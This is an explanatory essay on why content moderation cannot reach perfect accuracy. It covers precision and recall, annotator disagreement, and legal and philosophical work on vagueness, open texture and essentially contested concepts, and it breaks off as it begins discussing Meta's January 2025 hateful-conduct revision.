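# Limits on accuracy in content moderation set by ambiguous language and socially defined categories

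## How moderation decisions are made and scored

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts an online platform removes, which it restricts (for example, behind a warning screen) and which it leaves alone. Platforms base these decisions on a written set of rules called a content policy. These policies have grown long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, about 9,400 in X's and more than 26,000 in that of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of it, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

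Platforms remove some posts by mistake and leave up others that break the rules. Critics often blame indifference or unwillingness to spend money. Another explanation is that the rules are written in ordinary words, which are inexact, and that categories such as harassment or art exist only because people more or less agree on what belongs in them. If that is right, some errors would remain no matter how much money, care or computing went into moderation. Testing this claim requires knowing who or what makes the decisions and what a figure such as "91% precision" measures.

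### Choosing what to forbid, and sorting posts

Dave Willner helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a Harvard talk that Iyer (2024) published as *Transcript*, he divided moderation into two tasks. The first is choosing values, or what to forbid. The second is classification, or correctly judging whether each post is forbidden. He thinks people argue mostly about values because everybody has some, but that classification is what platforms are bad at.

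Willner's examples are cases where the values were hardly in dispute. Around 2009 and 2010, Facebook was in a long argument over breastfeeding photographs. Willner found the question of whether mothers may post them fairly dull, and thought the hard part was getting a moderation system to distinguish breastfeeding from other nudity consistently. A similar problem arose with the Pulitzer-winning photograph of a girl after a napalm attack in Vietnam. Most people would agree that Pulitzer winners should stay up, but nobody can apply that rule without knowing which photographs have won.

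Writing the rules and sorting posts under them overlap. A reviewer who has to decide whether a picture of a mother nursing a four-year-old counts as breastfeeding is making a small value judgment while sorting. But the distinction helps separate complaints about rules from complaints about sorting. A user who thinks Facebook should allow all nudity objects to the rule, and better sorting will not satisfy them. If Facebook removes a nursing photograph that its rules permit, that is a sorting error, and a moderation system's scores reflect only this kind of error.

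### Three kinds of sorter

Every sorter, whether a person or a machine, judges a post under a policy and gives it a label, which in the simplest case is "violates" or "does not violate". Sorters differ in the information they can see when they decide.

A human reviewer has little time to judge each post against a policy document. Meta's *How review teams work* says each reviewer works through a queue, sometimes with added context (for instance, a note on a word that is a slur from one speaker and a term of pride from another), and can pass hard cases to specialists. Meta's *How review teams are trained* says reviewers receive at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor. They probably rely on the policy document less than this suggests. Willner argued in Iyer's transcript that nobody can use a hundred-page text while making a thousand decisions a day, so reviewers read the rules,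 form a rough working version of them and apply it until someone corrects them. Reviewers often record only a label, and Meta does not require them to record their reasons beyond the classification. Meta once told the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on appeal, that it could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post.

A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from labels people have already given. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built one. Annotators, people who label examples for training, followed written instructions to sort texts into categories such as hate and self-harm. The model learned to predict their labels, and for a new text it returns a probability for each of eight categories. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", according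 to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), and has to infer a rule from what the flagged examples have in common. It therefore learns the annotators' mistakes along with their judgment. When the policy changes, the classifier keeps applying the old one until someone retrains it on new labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that relabelling the old data is often impractical.

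The newest moderation systems use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and include the policy in its input. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta give the model an instruction, the policy, the post and details of the account behind it (name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts). The model returns its reasoning, a label and a probability. Pinterest uses a similar arrangement to estimate how much rule-breaking material its users see. Its model returns a label, a short reason and a level of confidence, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). If the policy team rewrites a sentence, the next decision can follow the new wording without retraining.

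A model that reads the policy still depends on human labels. Liu and colleagues trained theirs partly by rewarding it for matching labels that people had set, and OpenAI rewarded its in-house policy-reading model for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than its published model does from the policy alone.

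Platforms mix these methods. Majumdar and colleagues report that on Bluesky, software applies the labels for pornography, graphic media and self-harm, while people decide what counts as rude, intolerant or threatening. Meta plans to rely less on outside moderators and more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

### Scoring a sorter

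To score a sorter, someone decides the right label for each post in a batch and counts how often the sorter gave that label. The labels that the scorer treats as correct are called the ground truth. A post is flagged if the sorter labels it as violating. A false positive is a flagged post that breaks no rule, and a false negative is a post that breaks a rule but isn't flagged.

Accuracy is the share of all posts that got the right label. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rules, and recall is the share of violating posts that the sorter flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Suppose 1,000 posts, 50 of them violating, go through four filters.

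| Filter | Violating posts flagged (of 50) | Permitted posts flagged (of 950) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 96% | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Broad | 40 | 60 | 93% | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Flags everything | 50 | 950 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |

The filter that flags nothing is 95% accurate because 950 of the 1,000 posts contain no violation, and it correctly does not flag them. It misses all 50 violations but is still more accurate than the broad filter, which finds 40 of them.

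Real traffic is more lopsided than this. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts unsafe, so a filter that flagged nothing there would be 97.3% accurate. Because Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled, they used F1 instead of accuracy to check their annotators. The European Commission nonetheless lists "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation among the things platforms must report under European law. That figure means little unless the platform also states which posts it counted.

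Bluesky's own system resembles the cautious filter. On the random sample it had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. The perfect precision is based on only a handful of flagged posts, so it deserves less weight than the poor recall. A weakness of F1 is that it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe posts. Majumdar and colleagues also collected posts that Bluesky had already flagged, and judged 84% of them unsafe. Flagging every post in that batch, as Bluesky had done, gives an F1 of 0.91. Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.92 on the same batch, barely better than flagging everything, and 0.60 on the random sample.

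The choice of denominator matters as much. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about 1 in 10 of its removals was a mistake, and that mistaken removals were less than 1 in 1,000 of all the content people produced. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first divides them by all removals, which gives one minus precision, and the second divides them by all content posted. Precision has since risen slightly, to around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). None of these figures measures recall, which depends on how much violating material Meta missed.

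When a sorter returns a probability, someone has to pick a threshold, the probability at which a post is flagged, before these scores apply. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but usually reduces precision. Liu and colleagues set their threshold using a separate batch of posts, to meet a target for precision and recall.

ROC AUC measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of permitted posts wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen violating post a higher probability than a randomly chosen permitted one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. When violations are rare, ROC AUC can make a system look better than it is. The broad filter in the table wrongly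 flags only 6% of permitted posts, which looks good on an ROC curve, but 60% of the posts it flags are permitted.

"Precision" also has an everyday sense, exactness of wording. Markov and colleagues use F1, which depends on precision as a score, but they also warn about loosely worded labelling instructions that "lack sufficient precision". A loosely worded rule may still produce flags that are nearly always right if it is applied only to the most blatant posts. From here on, "precision" refers only to the score, and "exactness" refers to wording.

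### Who makes the ground truth

Calculating any of these scores requires taking the ground truth as given, which is harmless for some tasks. Feerst (2022) notes in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* that people more or less agree when telling a dog from a muffin, but not when deciding whether a post is hate speech. "Don't confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem," he warns. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says that in theory two reviewers with the same post would always reach the same decision, but that their judgments can vary when the policy is not prescriptive enough.

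People make the ground truth, and where they differ they usually vote. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates its precision by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on. Two people may review the same post, with a third to break a tie. Majumdar and colleagues used the same scheme but did the labelling themselves. In the workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, policy makers first label a few hundred examples, and those labels define the standard for everyone after them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) used the majority answer of five annotators as its human verdict and left out posts where the majority answered "uncertain" or there was no majority.

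Reducing annotators' votes to a single label discards information about how much they disagreed. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) graded posts in four moderation datasets by the size of the majority behind each label, from unanimity down to half the votes or fewer, and the mix differed considerably between datasets. Once only the final label remains, a post that split five annotators three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed, and a system that sides with the two is marked wrong. Another panel of five might have voted the other way, which is one reason the best attainable score can fall short of 100%. Leaving out the undecided posts removes the hardest cases, so the resulting score probably overstates how well the system would do on everything a platform receives. Some datasets keep every annotator's answer, including the hate speech collection that *Knowing When to Escalate*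 (2026) used to find the posts people disagree about most.

A score therefore measures agreement with particular reviewers following particular instructions, and it can change when the reviewers or instructions change, even if the posts do not. Meta regularly publishes the prevalence of violating content, which Facebook (2019) defined as the share of views that go to such content. The company estimates it by sampling views and labelling what people saw. Late in 2025, the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent increase to new reviewer training and workflows that had changed how the sample was labelled. The 91% precision on Facebook is likewise the rate at which Meta's labellers, applying Meta's policy, agreed with decisions Meta had already made.

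## The argument that language limits accuracy

Much of Willner's Harvard talk of 21 March 2024, which Iyer published, dealt with practical reasons why moderation goes wrong. Reviewers have small working memories and get tired and bored. At Airbnb, where Willner had also worked, people on the outsourced safety teams stayed for about nine months on average. Better tools or better jobs might fix those problems. He also gave a reason that neither would remove, which is that the nature of language "probably caps how well we can do this".

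Willner gives the example of one person calling another an elephant. The word could mean that the person is old, wrinkled, grey, fat, wise or a Republican (the elephant is the party's symbol). A remark about someone's weight may break a rule against mocking people's bodies, but a compliment on their wisdom does not. The two people probably know which meaning was intended because they know each other. A reviewer who sees only the post does not, and Willner thinks no reviewer ever will. He argues that everyday language works well between people who share a context, but moderators read it from outside that context.

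Willner did not set this out in steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Platforms write their policies in ordinary words, and users write most of their posts in ordinary words too.
2. Some posts have two or more reasonable readings, and only some of those readings break a rule.
3. Some words in every policy have borderline cases, to which they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply.
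4. Reviewers and machines see only part of what the writer and the intended reader know.
5. Where these gaps affect the label, competent reviewers will sometimes choose different labels, and greater care will not bring them all to the same one.
6. A scorer counts one label per post as correct.
7. So some labels will count as errors however good the sorter is, and accuracy has a ceiling (the best score any system could reach) below 100%.

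The conclusion is about the accuracy that people and machines can reach reliably, since a sorter could match every label by luck. Feerst argues that if 50 people cannot agree whether a post breaks a rule, automating the decision will only produce the same controversial results faster and in greater numbers.

The seven steps do not establish how high the ceiling on accuracy is. Willner guessed that it is "probably fairly low", but the argument is as consistent with a ceiling of 99.9% as with one of 70%. Estimating the ceiling requires evidence about how many posts fall into the gaps.

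### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing context

A text is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. The post "Someone should shoot the mayor at Saturday's parade" is either a call for murder or a request for a photographer. A reviewer who opened the thread and found a camera club would have the answer within a minute. The obstacle is mostly time, since Willner's reviewers make about a thousand decisions a day, and spending a minute on each would take nearly 17 hours. Some ambiguity remains however much a reviewer checks, because the writer intended it. A man who comments "Lovely house, shame if it burned down" under a neighbour's photograph may have chosen those words so that he can deny the threat later.

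A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Suppose a policy bans "degrading comments about a person's looks" and a user writes "That haircut makes you look like a tired accountant". A reviewer who understands the sentence, and even knows both people, could still doubt whether mild mockery counts as degrading. Policy writers can reduce this doubt by replacing the broad word with a list. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed particular things to remove and added anything else that was sexually explicit. According to Willner, the moderators immediately began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands. A closed list would have prevented that, but it would also have let through anything its writers forgot to include. Lists also grow, and Willner says human reviewers can use a policy of at most five or six pages.

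Sometimes the post and the rule are both clear, but the reviewer lacks a fact needed to apply the rule. "See you at school tomorrow" is friendly from a classmate, but a threat from a stranger who has been sending a girl pictures of her front door. Rules about reclaimed slurs have the same problem. Most people accept that members of a group may use words that outsiders may not. Willner points out that to apply this idea, a platform has to know who belongs to the group, whom they are addressing and what the conversation is about. The platform could give reviewers much of this context, such as earlier messages and the account's history, but that would take money and time. It would also reduce users' privacy, because the platform would have to read private messages or keep records of people's ethnicity and sexuality. Even then, reviewers would not know what people had said to each other offline.

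Missing context is strictly a lack of information, not a problem with language. The elephant insult involves both problems, because the word has several readings and the fact that would show which one applies lies outside the platform. Part of the limit that Willner attributes to language therefore depends on what the platform lets reviewers see, and reviewers can be more accurate when they see more.

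### Why better definitions do not finish the job

Philosophers have argued about vagueness since ancient Greece, where the standard puzzle was the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. A rule against "flooding" a discussion raises the same puzzle. One message does not flood a discussion and five hundred do, but it is hard to believe that any single extra message makes the difference.

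Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Some, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains but that nobody can find out what it is. Others hold that no such number exists. A reviewer who mislabels the 37th message has made a mistake she could not have avoided if Williamson is right, while on the other view the message had no correct label. Neither view helps her do better. The platform can help by picking a number, say 30 messages an hour, and accepting that someone who sends 29 will go unpunished.

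Even an exact definition may not settle a case that nobody had in mind when writing it. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*, which attacked the theory that a statement is meaningful only if someone could conclusively verify it. As Margalit summarises his reasoning in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all. Waismann gave the example of gold, which chemists can define exactly. If a substance passed every test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation, the definition would not settle whether to call it gold.

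"Heap" already has borderline cases, while "gold" has none now but could acquire some. A policy writer can make a vague word more precise but can't rule out unforeseen cases. A ban on publishing intimate photographs of people without their consent looked fairly complete until software could produce convincing nude images of people who had never been photographed nude. A platform can rewrite the rule once it has seen such images, but reviewers have to label the first ones under the old wording.

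Open texture guarantees that hard cases will keep appearing, but there may be few at any one time. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami traces the idea of open texture to Wittgenstein's then unpublished work, and criticises Waismann for assuming that people can set a concept's boundaries only by defining it. If people can also set them by example and habit, a gap in a definition does less harm than Waismann supposed.

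Wittgenstein's argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) concerns how people follow any rule. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series that begins at 0 and adds 2 each time. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is carrying on in the same way. The examples he has seen also fit a rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that, and he could interpret anything the teacher says to correct him in more than one way. Wittgenstein thought that training and shared practice keep people's use of a rule consistent, and that interpreting the rule's text could not do this on its own.

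Wittgenstein's argument supports Willner's cap less than it may seem to, because the pupil is unusual and nearly everyone else writes 1002. It does explain how two reviewers can understand every word of the same policy and still apply it differently. It also gives a reason to expect that training them together, as Meta does, will help.

### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a law that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate at all, and that around this core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. In the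 penumbra, he wrote, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him".

Hart meant a judge by "the classifier", but the phrase fits a moderator just as well. He did not think such decisions were arbitrary, since a judge can argue well or badly that an aeroplane is not a vehicle for the purposes of this rule. But the argument depends on some idea of what the law ought to be, and its conclusion cannot be deduced from the word "vehicle" alone. This makes scores hard to interpret, because labels are right or wrong only in the core, and a scorer who marks one wrong in the penumbra is preferring somebody else's choice.

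The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same journal that even the core depends on more than words. He asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously allowed it, because nobody can apply a rule without asking what it is for, and a truck on a pedestal endangers no one. Moderators face the same difficulty when a policy bans terrorist propaganda and a museum posts a terrorist recruitment poster.

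Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether people side with Hart or Fuller. They gave 200 volunteers cases under four rules, including the park rule and a homeowner's ban on wearing shoes indoors, meant to keep the floor clean. When an action violated both the wording and the purpose (dirty boots), an estimated 93% said that it broke the rule. That fell to 62% when it violated only the wording (new, clean shoes), 22% when it violated only the purpose (muddy bare feet), and 4% when it violated neither. Wording mattered more than purpose, as Hart would expect, but more than a third of people excused a literal breach that didn't violate the rule's purpose. Volunteers with legal training answered similarly.

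In another of their experiments, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant's ban on dogs, introduced after one dog jumped about and barked. Of the volunteers, 96% said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 7% said that a goldfish did, and 48% said that a guide dog did. They had little doubt that a guide dog was a dog, rating it 6.45 on average on a scale where 7 meant "clearly yes". People disagreed about the rule even though the word "dog" clearly applied, so the restaurant would have benefited from an exception for guide dogs but not from a better definition of "dog".

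### Putting the rule to the public

The legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked Americans online whether each of 25 things was a vehicle. *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning*, by McAdams and Engel, charts the answers, some of which follow.

| Object | Share who called it a vehicle |
|---|---|
| Truck | 97% |
| Car | 95% |
| Ambulance | 93% |
| Aeroplane | 74% |
| Bicycle | 67% |
| Second World War truck turned into a memorial | 66% |
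| Electric wheelchair | 51% |
| Canoe | 45% |
| Skateboard | 32% |
| Roller skates | 15% |
| Crutches | 5% |

The answers resemble Hart's picture, with a core at the top, a penumbra through the middle and no sharp break between them. McAdams and Engel give the number of respondents as 2,835, but Tobia divided them among ten words and four methods, and the percentages are consistent with a group of 73. In a group that small, a figure near 50% could be off by about 11 points. The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure, because judges and law students gave much the same answers as everyone else. This similarity is also relevant to step 5 of the argument, since it shows that years of practice in reading rules did not lead people to agree on the word's meaning.

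Tobia asked only about the word "vehicle", not about a rule that uses it. Most people call an ambulance a vehicle, but few would keep one out of a park where someone was having a heart attack. In David Turner's game *No Vehicles in the Park*, players read the rule and some instructions on how to interpret it, then decide case by case whether someone has broken it. Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, analysed the answers of 36,902 players and found 9,432 different sets of answers. The most common set came from 11.7% of players. The second and third, with 8.5% and 6.5%, differed from each other only over a broken wartime tank in a memorial. Most of the players came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and Luu expects the wider public to be more divided.

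These numbers make people look more divided than they are about any one case. Suppose a game has 20 questions, and nine in ten players give the same answer to each one, independently of their other answers. Only 12% of players would then side with the majority every time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). Agreement on single cases matters more for a moderation score, which counts posts one by one. Agreement across whole sets of answers matters for whether users will ever be content with everything a platform decides, and Luu's pessimism about that seems right.

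Many players thought the game had failed to make its point. The top commenter on Hacker News called the answers "crystal-clear", arguing that the sign obviously meant cars, trucks and motorcycles and exempted the emergency services. Luu quotes a better test from another commenter, Michael Chermside, who suggested asking whether different people will give the same answers. Only 11.7% of players chose the same set of answers as the first commenter. A reviewer's certainty is likewise poor evidence that other reviewers would agree.

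### Masnick's impossibility theorem

The best-known claim that platforms cannot moderate well is *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, published in 2019 by Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt. He gave three reasons for his claim that moderation at scale "is impossible to do well".

One is that moderation nearly always displeases the people whose posts are removed, because they thought those posts belonged on the site. Removing nothing doesn't solve the problem, because spam and abuse soon fill an unmoderated site. Another is that moderation consists of subjective judgments, many of them in grey areas. Good judgments often need a great deal of context, which general rules leave little room for. The last is scale. A platform that makes a million decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes 1,000 mistakes a day. Facebook users were uploading 350 million photographs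 a day, according to a report that Masnick cites, and the same success rate would mean 350,000 mistakes a day.

Masnick named his theorem after Kenneth Arrow's. Arrow listed a few conditions that a fair voting system should meet and proved mathematically that no system for ranking three or more options can meet them all. Masnick lists no conditions, does not define "well", and admits that he has not formalised the idea. He invites readers to disprove it, but without a definition it is hard to say what would count as a disproof. The theorem is better read as a warning about expectations, which is how Masnick uses it. He says that companies can improve and should not give up.

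Only the point about subjectivity has much to do with language. Perfectly accurate moderation would still displease some people, since a spammer dislikes losing his advertisements even when the rule against them is clear. The point about scale would apply equally to a postal service that misdelivers one letter in a thousand, because it would make more mistakes as it grew even if its error rate stayed the same. This is why a journalist can always find a batch of bad decisions on a large platform, and why such a batch is little evidence of how often the platform errs.

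Masnick's evidence for subjectivity is an exercise at a conference of moderation specialists. The attendees spent an hour acting as moderators on eight cases and did not all agree on any of them. This result carries some weight because the attendees knew the work, but unanimity is a demanding test. In Tobia's survey, 97% of people called a truck a vehicle. If each of a hundred people independently had a 97% chance of saying yes, all of them would say yes only about 5% of the time. Masnick does not report how many attendees took each side, so they may have split evenly on the eight cases, or only one or two people may have dissented.

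### If most posts are clear

Most of what people post is nowhere near the boundary of a rule. Turner and the conference organisers chose their cases, and the objects in Tobia's survey were not a random sample of what people bring into parks, so these examples don't show how often doubtful cases arise. Nearly all the posts in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of Bluesky were safe, and Willner says that many of the posts reviewers see break no rule and are dull. Hart made a similar point about law, according to Pomona College course notes on his essay. He complained that sceptics exaggerated how unclear the law was, because some applications of a rule may be doubtful without the rule being doubtful in general. If contestable posts are rare, the ceiling on accuracy over all posts is close to 100%, and platforms can blame very little of their error on ambiguous language.

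Defenders of the argument can reply that reviewed posts are not a random sample. Few people report obviously harmless posts. Software can handle many of the blatant violations and pass the posts it cannot classify confidently to reviewers, who send hard cases to specialists. The share of contestable posts should rise at each stage.

The objection and the reply can both be true, because they concern accuracy over different sets of posts. Suppose that 10,000 posts in a million are contestable, and that the best possible sorter would match the ground truth on only 60% of those and get every other post right. It would make 4,000 errors, so its accuracy over the million posts would be 99.6%. If 20,000 of the posts go to human review, including 5,000 contestable ones, the same sorter would make 2,000 errors on the review queue, where its accuracy would be 90%.

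Those numbers are invented, and the reply needs real ones. Neither Willner nor Masnick gives a figure for how concentrated contestable posts are in review, and Willner's remark about white noise suggests that ordinary queues still contain plenty of easy posts. Contestable posts are probably most concentrated among appeals and specialist cases. A platform that blames language for errors in its everyday queue should have to show that the misjudged posts were contestable.

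Courts have always worked with vague words, which is the other half of the objection, but they manage partly because they have time and procedures that moderators lack. Judges hear both sides, call for missing facts and may spend weeks on one word. Feerst thinks that treating every dispute about a post this way would be too expensive for anyone. Even with these advantages, courts reach different conclusions. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that an aeroplane was not a vehicle under a law about stolen vehicles, and in 1973 the Iowa Supreme Court, in an unrelated case, treated an aircraft as a vehicle.

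Courts also have the authority to settle what a word in a statute covers. Once a country's highest court has decided, lower courts follow, and its decision is the correct answer. A platform can do something similar by giving one person or panel the last word and using their decisions as the ground truth. This challenges the step from 5 to 7, because disagreement among reviewers would no longer limit the score by itself. A sorter would only have to predict what the final authority would decide. That may be easy when a post is much like one already decided, but the policy will not determine the answer for a new kind of post, so the sorter will have to guess from past decisions, as lawyers do when they predict a judge's ruling.

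## The argument that social categories have no fixed boundary

Willner argues that for some moderation categories, nothing in a post itself makes it a member. "There's no art pixels," he said in the talk that Iyer published. Art is whatever a society has decided to treat as art, so a reviewer can't identify it from the image alone and has to know what other people have decided. Willner says the same of real names. He calls both "look-up questions" and thinks hourly workers answer them badly, because people get doctorates for remembering that many facts about individual works.

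Facebook's removal of the "Napalm Girl" photograph raises the same difficulty. The dispute happened in September 2016, though Willner loosely dates it to 2015. The picture, taken in 1972, shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running from her village, naked and burned. Facebook said it broke the rule against child nudity, and Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, accused the company of editing history (Solsvik and Abutaleb, 2016, *Facebook reinstates Vietnam photo after outcry over censorship*). Facebook at first defended the removal, arguing that it was "difficult to create a distinction" between this photograph of a nude child and others (Scroll.in, *Facebook puts iconic 'napalm girl' photo back up*). On Friday 9 September it reversed its decision and promised to restore the picture wherever it had removed it (Fortune, 2016). It explained that a picture of a naked child would "normally be presumed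 to violate" its standards, but that it recognised "the history and global importance of this image" (Cremer, 2016, *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo*).

Willner treats the case as a failure of memory. If the rule is that Pulitzer winners stay up, he is right, and the remedy is simple, because the list of winners is short and public and software can recognise copies of a known photograph. But Facebook's stated reason was global importance, and nobody keeps a list of globally important photographs. Two reviewers with perfect memories could still disagree about whether a picture of a starving child from a war that few people remember is globally important. The argument about social categories has to rest on cases like this one.

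### Facts that exist because people accept them

In *Social Ontology*, the American philosopher John Searle (2006) separates facts that could hold in a world without conscious beings, such as the gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon, from facts that could not. The second kind includes the fact that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill. Its physics and chemistry are not enough to make it money, because people also have to treat it as money.

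In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle describes the general form of social facts as "X counts as Y in context C". A banknote, for example, can buy things only because people collectively accept that it can, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape. Searle uses the term "status function" for a function that an object or person can perform only through collective acceptance.

Real names are socially defined. "Maria Lopez" is a particular woman's name because a registrar wrote it on a certificate, or because the people around her call her that. A drag performer may have one name on her passport and another that her friends, employer and audience all use. Whether her profile breaks a platform's real-name rule depends on which name the rule refers to. If the rule specifies the name on her passport, a reviewer who has the passport will hardly ever be wrong, even though that name is also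 a social creation.

Searle's distinction between epistemically objective claims and matters of opinion explains why. A claim is epistemically objective if people can find out whether it is true, whatever anyone feels about it. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is such a claim, while "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is a matter of opinion. A banknote has value only because of human attitudes, but its value is still epistemically objective, so somebody who thinks his twenty is a fifty is mistaken. Searle also points out that most money now has no physical form and consists of records on bank computers. No set of pixels defines money either, yet banks know everyone's balance to the cent.

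The legal voting age is exact, even though it is set by convention. A parliament that chose 18 could have chosen 17, and no physical change marks the boundary. A clerk with a birth certificate can apply the rule with almost no errors. Platforms have categories like this too, such as a minimum age for opening an account, or a ban on praising any group that appears on a published list. These rules may be hard to enforce because platforms lack information, as when children lie about their ages.

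The fact that people invented a category does not mean that nobody can apply it accurately. Willner's observation about art is true, but it does not set a limit on accuracy by itself. The argument also needs the premise that people go on disagreeing about what belongs in the category and nobody can give a ruling that the others accept. Neither condition is true of money, because people agree about what counts as money and central banks make the final decision.

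### A championship with no judges

The Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie thought some concepts would always be in dispute. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two possible disagreements about a picture. If two people disagree about whether it is painted in oils or tempera, they presumably agree on what oil paint is, and one of them has the facts wrong. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they probably disagree about how to use the phrase "work of art".

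Gallie uses an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, to explain what keeps such a dispute going. Each team has its own style of bowling, with one relying on speed and another on direction or spin. The game has no points system and no official judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and the fans of every team call their own side the champions. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Fans of the other teams can admit this, but they don't accept that it plays best, and they keep trying to win people over. Counting supporters therefore shows which team is most popular but doesn't settle which plays best. Similarly, when annotators disagree for this reason, a majority vote shows which label has the most support but doesn't settle their disagreement.

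Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if it meets seven conditions. People use the word to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders. Nobody can predict what people will count as an instance of it when circumstances change, a condition that resembles Waismann's open texture. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and uses it against them. All sides accept the same original model or tradition as authentic, so they are disputing one concept rather than confusing two. Finally, the rivalry plausibly sustains or improves that tradition.

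Art is one of his examples. People have variously emphasized the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition the artist works in, and the communication between artist and audience. Suppose a platform bans nudity but exempts art, and a student posts a nude self-portrait from her degree show. A reviewer who cares most about the artist's aim keeps it up. Another, who cares most about the audience's response, finds forty comments, all leering, and takes it down. The reviewers disagree even though they have the same picture and the same rule. Training them in art history would probably improve their arguments without leading them to agree, since art critics also disagree.

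Gallie did not think this made the dispute irrational, because a reason that leaves a committed opponent unmoved can still be a good reason for someone who is wavering to change sides. A platform can settle the dispute for its own purposes with a rule, such as exempting only works that a museum owns. Its reviewers would then agree nearly every time, but the student would still say the platform had removed her art.

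Gallie's account covers fewer moderation categories than it may appear to. "Harassment" and "hate speech" are terms of blame, so they fail his condition that an essentially contested term must praise an achievement. He also requires that competition between rival definitions help sustain a valuable tradition, which fits harassment poorly. Calling these concepts essentially contested therefore stretches his theory, and evidence that people keep disagreeing about them has to come from elsewhere.

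Some evidence for this argument comes from *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021), which collected 98 definitions of hate speech from academic papers, laws and platforms. Sang and Stanton used interviews and a panel of ten researchers to sort the elements of hate speech into eight groups, including the speaker, the target, the content, the intention and the impact. A definition based on intention and one based on impact will give different labels to an affectionate joke that its target found degrading. But different definitions may still draw the same boundary, and most of the 98 would presumably cover a call to burn down a mosque.

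The agreement figures that Sang and Stanton cite from earlier research are better evidence. In one project, two professional moderators who labelled the same comments had an agreement score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In another, annotators who read Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct shifted their judgements partly towards it, but scored only 0.29 on a similar scale. Reading the definition evidently did not make them agree on how to apply it.

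### Meta's revision of January 2025

A platform can change which posts break its rules by rewriting the rules. On 7 January 2025, Meta replaced its "hate speech" rules with rules on "hateful conduct", according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025). Schneider works for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in platforms' terms. The table combines his comparison of the rules with the wording that *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups* (Sharma, 2025) took from Meta's change log and that Fortune (2025) quoted.

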